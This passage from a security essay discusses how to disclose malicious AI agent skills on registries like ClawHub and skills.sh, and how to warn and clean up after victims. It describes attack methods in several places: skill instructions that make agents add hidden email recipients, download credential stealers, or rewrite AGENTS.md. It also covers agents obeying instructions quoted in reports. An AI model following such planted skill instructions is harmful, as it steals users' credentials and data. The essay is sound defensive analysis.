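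Disclosure deadlines carry over to registries quite well. Leaving a malicious skill up for another week exposes ClawHub's users to password theft but does little harm to ClawHub itself, so a deadline gives its staff a reason to hurry. The deadline can be far shorter than any of Project Zero's, because a registry has no patch to write and can restore a hidden skill if the report was wrong.

The best-known evidence for keeping flaws quiet is Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş's *Before We Knew It* (2012), which used records from 11 million computers to study attacks on flaws that were not yet public. These attacks typically lasted 312 days. After a flaw became public, attacks on it increased up to 100,000-fold. If a warning about a malicious skill had anything like that effect, it would be reckless to warn users before the skill is removed.

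There is little reason to expect a warning about a malicious skill to help other attackers exploit its victims. Anyone who learns of an ordinary software flaw can use it against every unpatched machine, but a malicious skill sends what it steals to one attacker's server, so a stranger who reads about it gains no access to the victims. To profit, the stranger would have to publish another skill and persuade people to install it. The exception is a skill that leaves machines open to anybody, for instance by starting a remote-control service without a password. Such a skill also creates a flaw that others can exploit, so the finder should withhold details that would help them find and enter those machines.

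The attacks behind the 312-day figure went on for so long because the people who could have stopped them did not know about them. Similarly, most of ClawHub's users did not know about omnicogg, even after JFrog's warning.

For a skill built as an attack, a sensible rule is for the finder to save the evidence, report the skill to the registry and the hosting companies, and tell them to expect a public warning in about a day if the skill is still up. A registry that works at PyPI's pace would usually remove the skill before then. The finder should warn users sooner if the skill is spreading fast, if someone else has already named it publicly, or if the registry has ignored earlier reports. The finder should wait longer only for a specific reason and with an end date, for example if a hosting company has promised to copy a server's logs by the next evening.

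### Telling publishers why a scan failed

When a scan marks a version of a skill as malicious, ClawHub can alert the publisher by email, and the publisher can then download the stored scan results. OpenClaw tells publishers to review the results, fix the listing, raise the version number and upload it again. Honest publishers need this help, but an attacker can use it to find out which line led to the skill's detection.

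Honest publishers have good reason to want an explanation, because the scanners often disagree. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) looked at 61,990 ClawHub skills that three scanners had all checked, and found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of them (38%). This doesn't prove that any verdict was wrong, since the scanners look for different things, but a skill can easily fail one check and pass the other two. Without the results, its publisher could only guess at what to change.

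The scanners also miss many skills that deserve a flag. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, and the reviewers agreed that 69 deserved one. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of such skills and the worst 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so the rates may not hold for all of ClawHub. Still, they suggest that many attackers would pass at least one of these scanners on the first attempt, without needing any feedback. The two TradingView skills of 17 May reused a lure that had appeared in more than 300 earlier skills, and ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

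Much of the feedback is already public. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each finding on a skill's audit page usually includes the reason for the flag, the relevant part of the skill and a recommendation. OpenClaw leaves out low-confidence findings and does not show its static scan as a separate result. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) accompanies OpenClaw and NVIDIA's release of scanner verdicts for 67,453 skill versions. Researchers can use these verdicts to measure and improve the scanners, but attackers can also use them to study which skills passed the scans. Withholding results from flagged publishers would therefore hurt honest publishers most, since they are less likely to look for ways around the scanner.

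Scan feedback is safer than an early public warning in one respect. ClawHub blocks downloads of a version that its scan marks as malicious, so no new users are at risk when the publisher gets the email. The attacker could still delete evidence kept on other sites or return with a better-disguised skill. ClawHub could reduce the first risk by saving a copy of every page a blocked skill links to before it sends the email, and the second by comparing each new upload with the blocked version. Removing an unexplained download fixes the problem, but if the publisher keeps it and only rewords the sentence that triggered the scanner, ClawHub's staff have good reason to review the whole account.

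## What to publish about a malicious skill

A warning about the invented invoice skill could give only its name or include the whole folder and the password stealer that the skill downloads. Each added detail helps somebody defend themselves, but some details also help attackers, and some can hurt a developer who did nothing wrong.

### Names and accounts

Users need only a skill's name to check their machines, and publishing it gives attackers almost nothing. But malicious skills often use the names of legitimate ones. Liu and colleagues found one publisher whose 85 skills each impersonated a different brand. They also found a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files, with three extra lines that made the agent run a script to upload the user's file. A warning that identified these skills only by display name would have scared users away from the originals. A full registry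 address avoids this problem, but it usually contains the publisher's account name.

Naming the account helps most when one publisher is behind many skills. For example, one publisher's 85 brand imitations made up 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. But readers may harass the account's owner, who may have lost control of it to an attacker or may otherwise be innocent.

In its ToxicSkills study of February 2026, Snyk named four ClawHub accounts and told users to remove every skill from them, which is advice anyone can follow. It also listed a GitHub user as a "threat actor" for keeping four malicious skills in a repository. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, makes only the narrower claim that the four skills should count as malicious. Three of them have names with short random endings, like the mass-produced copies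 on ClawHub. Snyk describes the four as not yet on ClawHub, but ClawHub had just deleted hundreds of such copies. The user may have written these skills, or may have installed them from ClawHub and saved them along with other files, and Snyk gives no evidence against the innocent explanation.

Unit 42 named the five skills it reported in June and listed several file hashes and the attackers' servers, but redacted the publishers' accounts. OpenClaw had already banned those accounts, so most readers lost little by not seeing them. The redaction gave the publishers little protection, though, because the text description of one screenshot appears to name the owner of the two TradingView skills, and JFrog had named omnicogg's publisher in March.

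### Hashes and server addresses

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A company can search its computers for files that match a published hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. An attacker can defeat the search by changing one character in the file, but many reuse the same file unchanged. *MalSkills* recovered 597 malicious samples from ClawHub's history and found 100 distinct ones after comparing hashes, so each hash covered about six uploads on average.

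Publishing a server address lets companies block it, but a curious reader may click on it. Unit 42 therefore puts brackets around the dots and writes "hxxp" instead of "http", which stops most software from turning the address into a link. Snyk's article on clawdhub1 printed working addresses for the attacker's text-sharing page and GitHub repository.

Some of these addresses belong to legitimate companies. Unit 42's list includes pages on GitHub and on two text-sharing sites. A defender should block only the listed page, since other people use the rest of the site for ordinary work.

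Unit 42 also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information and add it to their products. This protects those companies' customers without requiring them to read anything, but it does less for someone who runs an agent at home without such a product.

### Detection rules

A scanner can use a detection rule to catch copies of a malicious skill that no longer match a known name or hash. Attackers can use the rule too, by rewriting a skill until it no longer matches.

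The 85 brand imitations shared 26 identical lines. Any registry could easily search for those lines, but the publisher could reword them in an afternoon. A broader rule, matching skills that both collect credentials and run external code, caught 83 of the 85 but only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills in the study. The publisher would find it harder to evade this rule without giving up part of the attack. The comparison covers only malicious skills, so it does not show how many legitimate skills would also match.

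Keyword rules have a lower maximum detection rate. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* tested one on 21 skills with planted instructions. The planted instruction was among the ten highest-ranked passages in 86% of the skills. Examining more passages would not have helped, because the rule ranked only passages that contained a listed word.

Keeping the rules private offers only partial protection. Snyk's scanner is free, but *MalSkills* notes that it depends on Snyk's services and an internal database of signatures. An attacker may not need to read that database, because they can run the scanner on a draft skill and get a sentence or two explaining each finding.

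### The full text and working samples

A researcher can explain an ordinary software flaw without publishing the attack code. This is harder with a malicious skill, because its text may be the attack. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills, and 84.2% of those features were in SKILL.md.

One email skill told the agent to add a hidden recipient to messages without asking or telling the user. Registry staff could learn what to look for from those few lines, but a criminal could also copy them and change the address. Liu and colleagues printed a rewritten version with a placeholder address, which conceals the attacker's identity but still shows the method.

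The paper argues that attackers already use these techniques, so describing them adds no new capability. This is persuasive when the malicious skill is a few sentences of plain English that anyone could have written. It is less persuasive for stranger cases, such as a skill that sent all of an agent's requests to Claude through the attacker's server, because few criminals are likely to have thought of that. The paper does leave out the server's real address.

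Publishing a malicious skill's full text can also expose other people's secrets. Snyk found passwords, keys or similar secrets written into 32% of the skills it confirmed as malicious. Some were the attackers' own, such as passwords for locked archives, but honest developers also leave keys in skills by accident.

A working sample includes the scripts as well, and ideally the payload. Scanner developers need samples to test their tools, and investigators need them to find out what an attack steals. But anyone else who gets a sample can upload it again under a new name.

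### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP, at one request per second. Two of the researchers defined 14 suspicious patterns, including code that reads keys from the machine's settings and commands that download and run a script. Ordinary text matching found most of these patterns. To find instructions that were hidden or meant to override the user, they also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read each SKILL.md. This static analysis, which examines a skill without running it, narrowed the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates.

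The container tests had a 60-second limit and ran each skill several times with different requests. Monitoring tools recorded network connections, file access and any attempt to send out the fake keys.

The same two researchers separately reviewed the 762 skills that set off an alarm. They read the logs and code, compared each skill's advertised behavior with its actual behavior, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2, meaning "probable". They disagreed about nine skills and decided on those only after getting more evidence, such as recordings of credentials leaving the container. They confirmed 21 malicious skills from skills.rest and 136 from SkillsMP. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal behavior looked suspicious, such as password managers and penetration-testing skills.

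Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their method flags as malicious are malicious. They measured this on 300 skills, half of them drawn from the 157 they had already confirmed as malicious. The test therefore shows that the method's results match its own reviewers' judgments, but not that those judgments were correct.

The researchers also examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 93.2% of these as dormant malware, meaning harmful code that waits for conditions the test did not create. If the sample is representative, about 3,850 of the unconfirmed candidates are malicious. More than nine in ten of the original candidates would then be malicious, and static analysis alone would have been nearly sufficient. Yet the researchers' whole case for running the skills is that static analysis cannot distinguish malice from ordinary use. The dormant label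 is therefore probably too broad, and they were wise not to accuse anyone based on it.

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 confirmed skills, with evidence, before publishing. When they submitted the paper, 147 were gone, and the registries later removed or deindexed the other ten. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation of their verdicts, but a registry that deleted every reported skill without checking would have the same record. Deindexing also left some files online. The *MalSkills* researchers found that many of the repositories had disappeared, but they could still retrieve 57 of the 157 skills.

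### What they released and what they held back

Liu and colleagues published their labels, statistics and detection code. They withheld publishers' names and repository links, and identified each skill by a number instead. Researchers who want the full samples must apply with an institutional affiliation and a verifiable work email. They must also describe their project, promise not to pass the samples on, and acknowledge which skills are still online. Approved applicants get a link that expires.

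The researchers also withheld the list of 4,287 candidates, partly because it could serve as a catalogue of malware. Anyone can produce a similar list by running the published code, which took the researchers about 72 hours on a large server. The restrictions therefore stop casual misuse better than they stop a patient attacker. They also shut out volunteers and researchers without an institution, who do much of the work of finding malicious skills.

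The anonymity is incomplete because the paper gives the display names of several skills and, in one case, identifies software packages that three publishers had in common. A reader could trace those packages to their developer with a single search and might then blame the developer for what the publishers did. Most people who installed one of the 157 skills cannot tell from the paper that they did. Liu and colleagues could have helped them by publishing the registry addresses once the skills were gone, at least where the evidence was strongest.

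Publishing the code did not make the results easy to reproduce. *MalSkills* ran the published code on the 57 skills it had retrieved and detected only six, then caught nine in a separate set of 100 malicious skills. Some of the attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, which would leave less behaviour to observe. *MalSkills* was also promoting a competing scanner. But the gap is large, and outsiders would need the original samples and logs to explain it.

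### Open collections

The biggest public source of malicious ClawHub skills is OpenClaw's copy of the registry on GitHub, which was never meant for that purpose. OpenSourceMalware gave its readers a search query that finds 40 of them there, and *MalSkills* recovered its 597 samples from the same archive. The archive was valuable for that research, but it was a poor way to distribute malware to researchers because people who copied it for other reasons got the malicious skills too.

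*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a scan of 134,934 skills from three registries. The researchers published more than 200 of them, both malicious and harmless, with labels for the type of attack. Before publishing, they reported every confirmed malicious skill to the registries. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the collection, but argue that the skills were already public, so the release saves defenders work without meaningfully changing how much work attackers have to do.

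That argument is strongest on the day of release. If the registries then remove the skills, the dataset may become the easiest place to get them. The dataset also saves attackers some searching because it singles out skills that got past existing scanners. Still, 34 of the 82 hidden malicious skills were installers, and those that fetch their malware from a server do little once the server is offline. Scanner developers gain more from such a collection than attackers do, if its curators disable the addresses and remove any working keys.

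*ClawHub Security Signals* describes a dataset containing the text of skills, some of their bundled files, and scanner verdicts. OpenClaw and NVIDIA removed 387 values that looked like secrets before releasing it. The dataset includes skills that people have confirmed as malicious, but the first version doesn't identify them. It gives only the automated verdicts, which users are asked not to treat as established fact.

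Snyk's technical report omits some confirmed cases because they were still active or contained sensitive information. It also links to eight malicious skills that were still live. These choices are compatible if the omitted cases would have revealed more than a name and an address, but Snyk does not explain how it decided which cases to omit.

| Source | Published openly | Held back |
|---|---|---|
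| Liu and colleagues | Labels, statistics and detection code | Publishers' names and repository links; full samples, except on request |
| Unit 42 | Skill names, hashes and server addresses | Most publishers' accounts |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Links to eight live skills, with their publishers' accounts | Some active or sensitive cases |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | More than 200 labelled skills | None of the confirmed malicious skills |
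| *ClawHub Security Signals* | Text and some files from 67,453 skills, with automated verdicts | Secrets and human verdicts |

*MalSkills* reports its findings as totals for each registry and type of attack. The registries had not responded to the researchers' reports of 400 skills, so the researchers had only their own judgement to rely on. Publishing totals warns readers about the scale of the problem without accusing particular publishers, but it does not help anyone avoid a particular skill.

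### Accusing honest developers

Malicious skills are rare, so even a good scanner can flag more benign skills than malicious ones. At the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed, 16 in every 10,000 skills would be malicious. A scanner that caught all 16 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would flag about 116 skills, and about 100 of them would be benign.

Many real scanners make more mistakes than that. In the *MalSkills* test on 100 popular benign skills, the MalSkills scanner wrongly flagged 5, and a tool called Skill-Security-Scan flagged 50. Accuracy also varied between registries. Reviewers confirmed 230 of the 252 skills that the MalSkills scanner flagged on ClawHub, but only 25 of the 97 it flagged on Skills Directory.

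Human reviewers also leave many cases unresolved. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, two reviewers read 359 flagged skills. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be offensive security tools and 27 to be false alarms, and could not settle the other 121. The paper reports a precision of 83%, which excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. The reviewers confirmed 36% of all the skills they read as malicious.

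A careless headline can also make flawed skills look malicious. Snyk's headline for its ToxicSkills post claims 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the post, 1,467 skills had some kind of security flaw, and reviewers had confirmed 76 malicious payloads. *MalSkills* then repeated the headline's claim. Anyone who relied on it would think that nearly 1,400 skills with possible mistakes were attacks.

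The abstract of *ClawdPwned* names publishers whose skills it calls "likely malicious". One of these skills, a shopping skill, collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, according to the abstract. A legitimate shopping skill might do both. To show malice, a finder would need evidence that the skill sent the card details somewhere it shouldn't or bought things the user had not asked for.

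*ClawHub Security Signals* warns that "advisories are not accusations" and reports that ClawHub's automated review rated 25,504 skills suspicious but only 206 malicious. One of the suspicious skills, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices and could accept commands through Telegram, a messaging app, without making this clear to users. The paper treats this as poor disclosure by a well-meaning developer, yet it prints the maintainer's account name, which it did not need to make its point.

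Liu and colleagues have the best safeguards of these studies. They called a skill "malicious" only after two people had confirmed its behaviour, and they left ambiguous cases to the registries without making public accusations. They also refused to name anyone, which is stricter than necessary. A finder can reasonably name an account after at least two people have checked the skill and the report includes the evidence, such as the harmful line or a record of stolen data leaving a test machine. If the evidence shows only that a skill is risky, the finder should describe the risk without commenting on the publisher's motives.

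### Agents that read the report

Agents read security reports too. Koi presented its report on the ClawHub campaign in the voice of an OpenClaw agent that spends most days analyzing code and writing reports. An agent that reads a report quoting a malicious skill word for word will also read the attacker's instructions.

An agent that reads a security report might obey malicious instructions quoted in it. Snyk's technical report explains how a benign skill can fetch a forum post containing an attacker's instructions, which the agent may treat as legitimate commands. *MalSkills* warns that instructions embedded in a skill can mislead the language models used to scan it. Quotations can also cause scanners to flag harmless skills, since several of the 27 false alarms were skills that warned users about malware. But none of these studies tested whether an agent would obey an instruction quoted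 in a security report, where the surrounding text identifies it as an attack.

An easy precaution is to make sure a quoted instruction would do no harm if an agent followed it. The hidden recipient in Liu and colleagues' version of the email skill has an address at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. Snyk's ToxicSkills post includes an encoded command that would send the user's Amazon cloud keys to attacker.com, an ordinary domain that somebody can own. A person or agent that ran the command could therefore give real keys to a stranger.

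## Reaching people who have already installed the skill

Suppose ClawHub, GitHub and the companies hosting the payload have all acted on the reports about the invented invoice skill. Someone who installed it last week still has the folder on their laptop. The setup step no longer works, but their agent will load the skill the next time they ask about an invoice, and any script inside the folder still runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that a skill is a directory of plain files that the user copies, and that the format has no way to withdraw those copies.

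Deleting the folder may not end the attack either. The attacker still has any stolen passwords, and the skill may have left a scheduled task behind, like the fake updaters Unit 42 found. The skill may also have changed the agent's standing instructions. Li and colleagues describe skills that write to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which some agents read when they start. The agent cannot distinguish these additions from instructions the user wrote, so it may keep following them after the skill is gone.

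### The archive that kept removed skills

Skills removed from ClawHub stayed available in openclaw/skills, OpenClaw's public copy of ClawHub on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms' *openclaw/skills* dates the repository to 6 January 2026 and lists 294 forks (copies made by other GitHub users) by 14 February. OpenSourceMalware told OpenClaw's team about the leftover skills several times.

The archive also supplied skills.sh, another registry. The skills.sh page *gitclaw* (2026) gives openclaw/skills as the source of a backup skill. Another skill listed there from the same archive required "openclaw-agent", the fake program common in the ClawHub malware that Guo and colleagues collected. Snyk's audit flagged that skill on its page, but a malicious skill could evidently reach skills.sh users through the archive whether or not ClawHub still listed it.

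OpenClaw's team later added a warning, which is only a partial fix. The warning is missing from an early fork, *oogdevs/skills* on GitHub, but appears in a later copy, *haosdent/skills*. It says that the team keeps malicious skills "for a short time for further analysis" and advises people to download skills only from the website. Malicious skills were still in the archive two months after OpenSourceMalware's complaint. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which cites a snapshot from 6 April, collected 1,613 of them and describes the archive as including skills that ClawHub had removed.

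VoltAgent's *Restore valid skills and update links to user directory level* records the removal of 143 entries from a popular list of OpenClaw skills because the publishers' folders no longer existed in the archive. The note gives no reason for the folders' disappearance, and some publishers may have withdrawn their own work. There is no clear sign of a general clean-up. Even a thorough clean-up would leave the forks, and anyone could recover the deleted files from the repository's history unless OpenClaw also rewrote it.

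Skills also spread without any official archive. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces one instruction to run a nonexistent npm package to 237 GitHub repositories. About 100 were forks that kept the file in the same place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. The instruction was an honest mistake, but a malicious one would spread just as easily.

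### The Paperclip skills on skills.sh

A campaign that the security company Zenity described in August 2026 shows how little fast removal can do for existing users. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an account called karli-paperclip set up a lookalike GitHub organization on 2 July and copied into it all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills. The copied skills were still harmless when skills.sh first recorded installs of them on 5 July.

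On 11 July the attacker added the same malicious setup guide in seven places. The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide instructed the agent to download and run a credential stealer, and presented this as the supported way to install Paperclip. On a Mac or Linux machine, the stealer checked 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day.

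Zenity's researchers noticed the malicious skills late on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. That is a good response for this field, but the skills had been malicious for 22 days.

The same attacker also tried PyPI, with much less success. Other researchers spotted one malicious package in under two hours on 13 July and a second within an hour on 20 July. Both packages sent stolen data to the same server as the skills. Searching public skills for that server's address in mid-July would probably have exposed the Paperclip family more than two weeks earlier.

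By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity Labs caution that these are not unique users and that the number of victims is unknown. Many of the skills referred to one another and came from one repository, so one person could easily add several installs to the total. Individual skills repeatedly showed counts near 300,000, as we would expect if most installers took the whole family. In that case, there were closer to 300,000 separate installations than 1.7 million, and many of those could come from build servers that reinstall their tools for every job.

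The counter may also be open to manipulation. Li and colleagues describe how the security company Mitiga inflated the download count of its own test skill on skills.sh in February. Zenity does not accuse this attacker of doing the same. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the 1.7 million in a headline about victims, which the evidence does not support, but it correctly noted that users still had to remove their own copies by hand.

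Anyone who installed the skills between 5 and 10 July got clean setup instructions, and a plain copy would have stayed clean until the user updated it. A warning that gave only the skills' names would have alarmed those people and users of Paperclip's real skills, which have the same names. Zenity published the repository's address, the dates and the hashes of the malicious files, which is enough to distinguish these two groups from each other and from people who have the malicious files.

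### What a notice should tell victims to do

Zenity advises defenders to check first whether anyone used the affected skills or packages. They should then search their network logs for contact with the attacker's server and their machines for traces of the malware. If the stealer ran, Zenity recommends treating the machine as compromised. If defenders cannot rule out that it ran, Zenity recommends replacing every credential it could have accessed.

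This suits a company that keeps network logs. Someone at home usually has none, and this malware deleted its downloaded program after running it, so finding nothing proves little. A notice for both kinds of reader could give these steps:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the internet.
2. Compare the skill with the full address, dates and hashes in the notice. Look in project folders as well as the agent's main skills folder, because there may be several copies.
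3. Write down when you installed it, and save a locked archive of the folder somewhere the agent will not load it.
4. From a different, clean device, change passwords and cancel keys and login sessions. Start with email and with accounts that control money or other accounts. Move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.
5. Delete every copy of the skill. Then check scheduled tasks, start-up files, the agent's settings and its standing instructions for anything the skill added. If an unknown program ran, erase the machine and reinstall its software.
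6. Check your accounts for activity since the installation date, and tell your employer if work credentials were on the machine.

The fourth step comes before the fifth because a thief can use a stolen key within minutes, while cleaning a machine may take all day. The fourth step requires a second device because a stealer that is still running could collect the new passwords too. Someone with only one computer should probably use a phone for the most important accounts before starting the clean-up.

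Not every skill requires all six steps. A notice about money-radar, for example, could leave out the fourth, because that skill took no passwords. Telling everyone to erase their computer, whatever the skill did, would teach people to ignore the next notice.

### Getting the notice to them

The registry is the obvious party to send a warning, but it often does not know who installed the skill. People could download skills from ClawHub without logging in, and the public counter on skills.sh cannot show how many people installed the Paperclip family. A registry could let users leave an email address at installation, to be used only for security warnings. Many would decline, and the registry would have to protect the list of addresses. Companies that tie a plugin to a signed-in account, as OpenAI does in managed workspaces, can more easily contact affected users.

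A registry can at least leave a notice where the skill used to be. Of the 627 malicious ClawHub skills that Zhao and colleagues looked up in July, only 23 still had a record, 19 of them labelled malicious and four suspicious. A user who searched for any of the other 604 would find nothing, and might reasonably think the publisher had lost interest. ClawHub could leave a placeholder there, as npm does for malware, and add the dates and clean-up steps with very little work.

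Public warnings reach people whom the registry cannot, but only if they happen to look. ThaiCERT's February notice about the ClawHub campaign shows 5,365 views, but nobody knows how many of those readers had installed one of the skills.

The agent itself is a more promising way to warn users, because it runs on every machine where the skill can do further harm through the agent. It could hash each installed skill's files, compare the hash with a list of known malicious skills, and show a warning before loading a match.

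Some add-ons, such as Koi's Clawdex, already work roughly this way. Tessl lists a set of ClawSec tools that monitors a feed of advisories, verifies cryptographic signatures and asks for the user's approval before acting on a malicious skill. Asking first is wise, because ClawSec's own scan had listed an apparently harmless browser skill as malicious. But an add-on protects only people who choose to install it, and they are probably more careful than average. A malicious skill with the same privileges as the add-on could also switch it off. Agent makers could avoid the first problem by building the check into their products, and reduce the second by running it outside the agent's reach.

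### Disabling a skill from a distance

Browsers and code editors do more than warn users. Google can disable a malicious Chrome extension on computers that already have it, and Mozilla can block one in Firefox. Microsoft keeps a list of malicious extensions that its editor, VS Code, removes automatically. Each company can do this because its browser or editor manages its own extensions, identifies each one by a unique ID, and regularly checks with the company for changes.

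The switch has no effect until somebody decides to use it. In January 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* described two coding assistants that worked as advertised while sending every file the user opened to servers in China. Both were still available on Microsoft's marketplace when the article appeared. Disabling them afterwards would stop further copying but would not recover the source code already sent.

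Skills are harder to disable precisely. A skill's header does not identify a verified publisher, so an agent that blocked every skill called "paperclip" would have disabled the real one along with the copy. Blocking by hash avoids that mistake, but the list of hashes needs constant updating. Zenity Labs list two hashes for the malicious paperclip skill because the attacker changed it during the campaign. Several companies' agents read the same skill format, and each company would have to adopt the list.

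It is reasonable to worry about giving companies this power, because a false alarm could break honest tools on thousands of machines at once. *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills and rated more than 3,000 malicious and more than 25,000 suspicious. Automatically blocking the malicious skills might be justified if people had confirmed the verdicts, but blocking the suspicious ones would be reckless because they probably include many legitimate skills with broad powers. A sensible default would be for the agent to stop loading a confirmed malicious skill, explain why, and leave the files in place as evidence. The user should be able to overrule the block. The agent should accept only a signed list of skills to block, because otherwise an attacker could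 use the mechanism to turn off security tools.

If every copy of a malicious skill depends on one outside address, defenders who control that address can disarm all the copies without touching anyone's computer. Aikido did something similar for the mistaken instruction in 237 repositories by registering the missing npm package before an attacker could. Shutting down the Paperclip attacker's domain would have stopped the setup guide from delivering its stealer, even in copies nobody had found. Zenity's account does not mention any action against the domain.

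An attacker can use the same control to make skills malicious after people have installed them. In June 2026, the company Air Security published a harmless-looking skill that consulted an outside page, then changed the page after the skill had passed review. According to Li and colleagues, the demonstration gave Air Security control of more than 26,000 agents. In September, Hoppe (2026) still called the attack "live" in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. A company that took over such a page could replace the instructions with a warning, but it would then be instructing strangers' agents, so serving an empty page is safer.

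### Identifiers and advisory feeds

Automatic warnings need a machine-readable list of malicious skills. The CVE catalogue largely serves this purpose for ordinary flaws, but malware usually gets no CVE number unless someone has hidden it in a legitimate product. A skill built as an attack has no fixed version for users to install, and an attacker who uploads hundreds of copies in a day could fill the catalogue with entries for skills that nobody needs to patch.

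The Open Source Security Foundation's malicious-package records fill this gap for software packages. A researcher or an automated scanner submits a report that identifies the registry, the package and the malicious versions. Each accepted report gets an ID beginning with MAL. The records use the same machine-readable format as OSV's vulnerability entries, so tools that read those entries can also read these records. A record covers every version of a package that was malicious from the start, but only the poisoned releases of a legitimate package such as litellm.

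In the Paperclip campaign, the first PyPI package was recorded as MAL-2026-10484, which Zenity Labs credits to Amazon's automated scanner and a researcher named Kamil Mańkowski, and the second as MAL-2026-10869. Zenity gives no such number for any of the campaign's skills, although they stayed up far longer. The foundation's database appears to have no regular category for skills, and its records require a package name and version in a registry that the format recognizes.

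The format can also describe a range of commits in a Git repository, which may solve this problem. A record for the fake Paperclip repository could begin with the commit of 11 July, so it would not flag copies made earlier. But an installed skill is often just a folder, with nothing to show which commit it came from. The record would therefore need file hashes too, and the installation tool should save the source address and version next to the skill.

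Security companies have started building their own lists in the meantime. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted for analysis, and OpenSourceMalware's database accepts reports of malicious skills. Socket has come closest to a usable identifier. Its audit in skills.sh's *openclaw* (2026) labels a skill with the registry, the publisher's repository, the skill's name and a code for the exact version. This label would distinguish the real Paperclip skills from the copies, but other companies have no obligation to use Socket's scheme.

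A user who finds an unfamiliar skill on a laptop may therefore have to search several databases under different names, and finding nothing in one doesn't rule out a record in another. A shared record would help only if software on the laptop checked it. Tools such as Dependabot would usually miss a skill that someone copied into a folder by hand, because the project doesn't list it as a dependency.

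## Weaknesses in agents and registries, and disputes over what counts as a flaw

A malicious skill works because a registry listed it and an agent ran it with the user's privileges. Removing the skill doesn't change how the registry or the agent works, so the person who found it may also want to report a weakness in one of them. The maker of the agent or registry may reply that its product worked as designed.

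Whether that reply is fair depends on the product's trust boundary, the line its maker promises attackers cannot cross. If a game on your phone reads your text messages without permission, the phone has a flaw that its maker should fix. But the game's developer is to blame if you gave the game permission to read the messages and the developer sold them, since the phone's permission controls worked as promised.

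### OpenClaw's trusted plugins

Besides skills, OpenClaw accepts plugins, which are code that runs inside the agent's own process. *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to OpenClaw's security policy, gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other code on the machine, so users should expect it to read files and run commands. Proof that an installed plugin is malicious is not enough to establish a flaw in OpenClaw. A report has to show that somebody got past a control, for example by loading a plugin without logging in or by escaping a sandbox (a restricted area for running code).

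OpenClaw also stated this rule in a security advisory about a function that plugins use to run commands. GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), dated 3 March, describes plugins as trusted code and says the advisory tracks a clarification of the boundary. Yet it also rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10, classes the problem as command injection, and tells everyone with a version older than 2026.2.19 to upgrade.

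Plugins can still run commands after a user upgrades. Scanning software checks the version numbers but not the explanation, so it will mark the machine as vulnerable before the upgrade and safe afterwards. The score is also misleading because it assumes that no private data leaks, when a malicious plugin could read every file that OpenClaw can. A note in the documentation would have explained the rule without suggesting that an upgrade changes it.

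The rule itself is reasonable. A plugin has the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw, so if the developers blocked one function for running commands, a malicious plugin could run them another way. Promising to contain plugins would therefore give users false confidence. Without the rule, every malicious plugin would also count as a new flaw in OpenClaw, and its developers would have to issue advisories for problems they couldn't fix by changing their code.

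One objection to relying on users' trust is that they cannot judge what they install. OpenClaw tells them to load only plugins they "explicitly trust", but gives them little basis for deciding which to trust. Unit 42 reports that most skills do something their descriptions don't declare, usually because of careless documentation. Users who rejected every such skill would have few left, but if they accepted them, they would learn to ignore undeclared behavior as a warning sign.

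This objection is a good argument for moving the boundary, as phone makers did when they isolated each app and made it ask for access, but it doesn't make a malicious plugin a flaw in OpenClaw. Moving the boundary would break some plugins and give users more permission requests, many of which they would approve without reading. OpenClaw already has a sandbox mode, but users have to turn it on.

OpenClaw accepts some responsibility for what people install. Its published threat model includes ClawHub's skills and third-party plugins among the risks to the project. Someone who finds a malicious plugin should therefore report it to the registry that lists it, and could publicly propose a stricter boundary. The proposal doesn't need to be secret, because attackers can already read in OpenClaw's policy what a plugin can do.

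### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

A larger argument about trust boundaries began on 7 January 2026, when OX Security reported a problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to Anthropic, the protocol's creator. Under MCP's STDIO transport, an application starts an MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. The developer gives Anthropic's software library a command, and the library runs it.

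OX Security objected that the library will run any command. It also runs the command before checking that the result is an MCP server. If the command deletes a folder instead of starting a server, the application reports a failed connection, but the folder has already been deleted.

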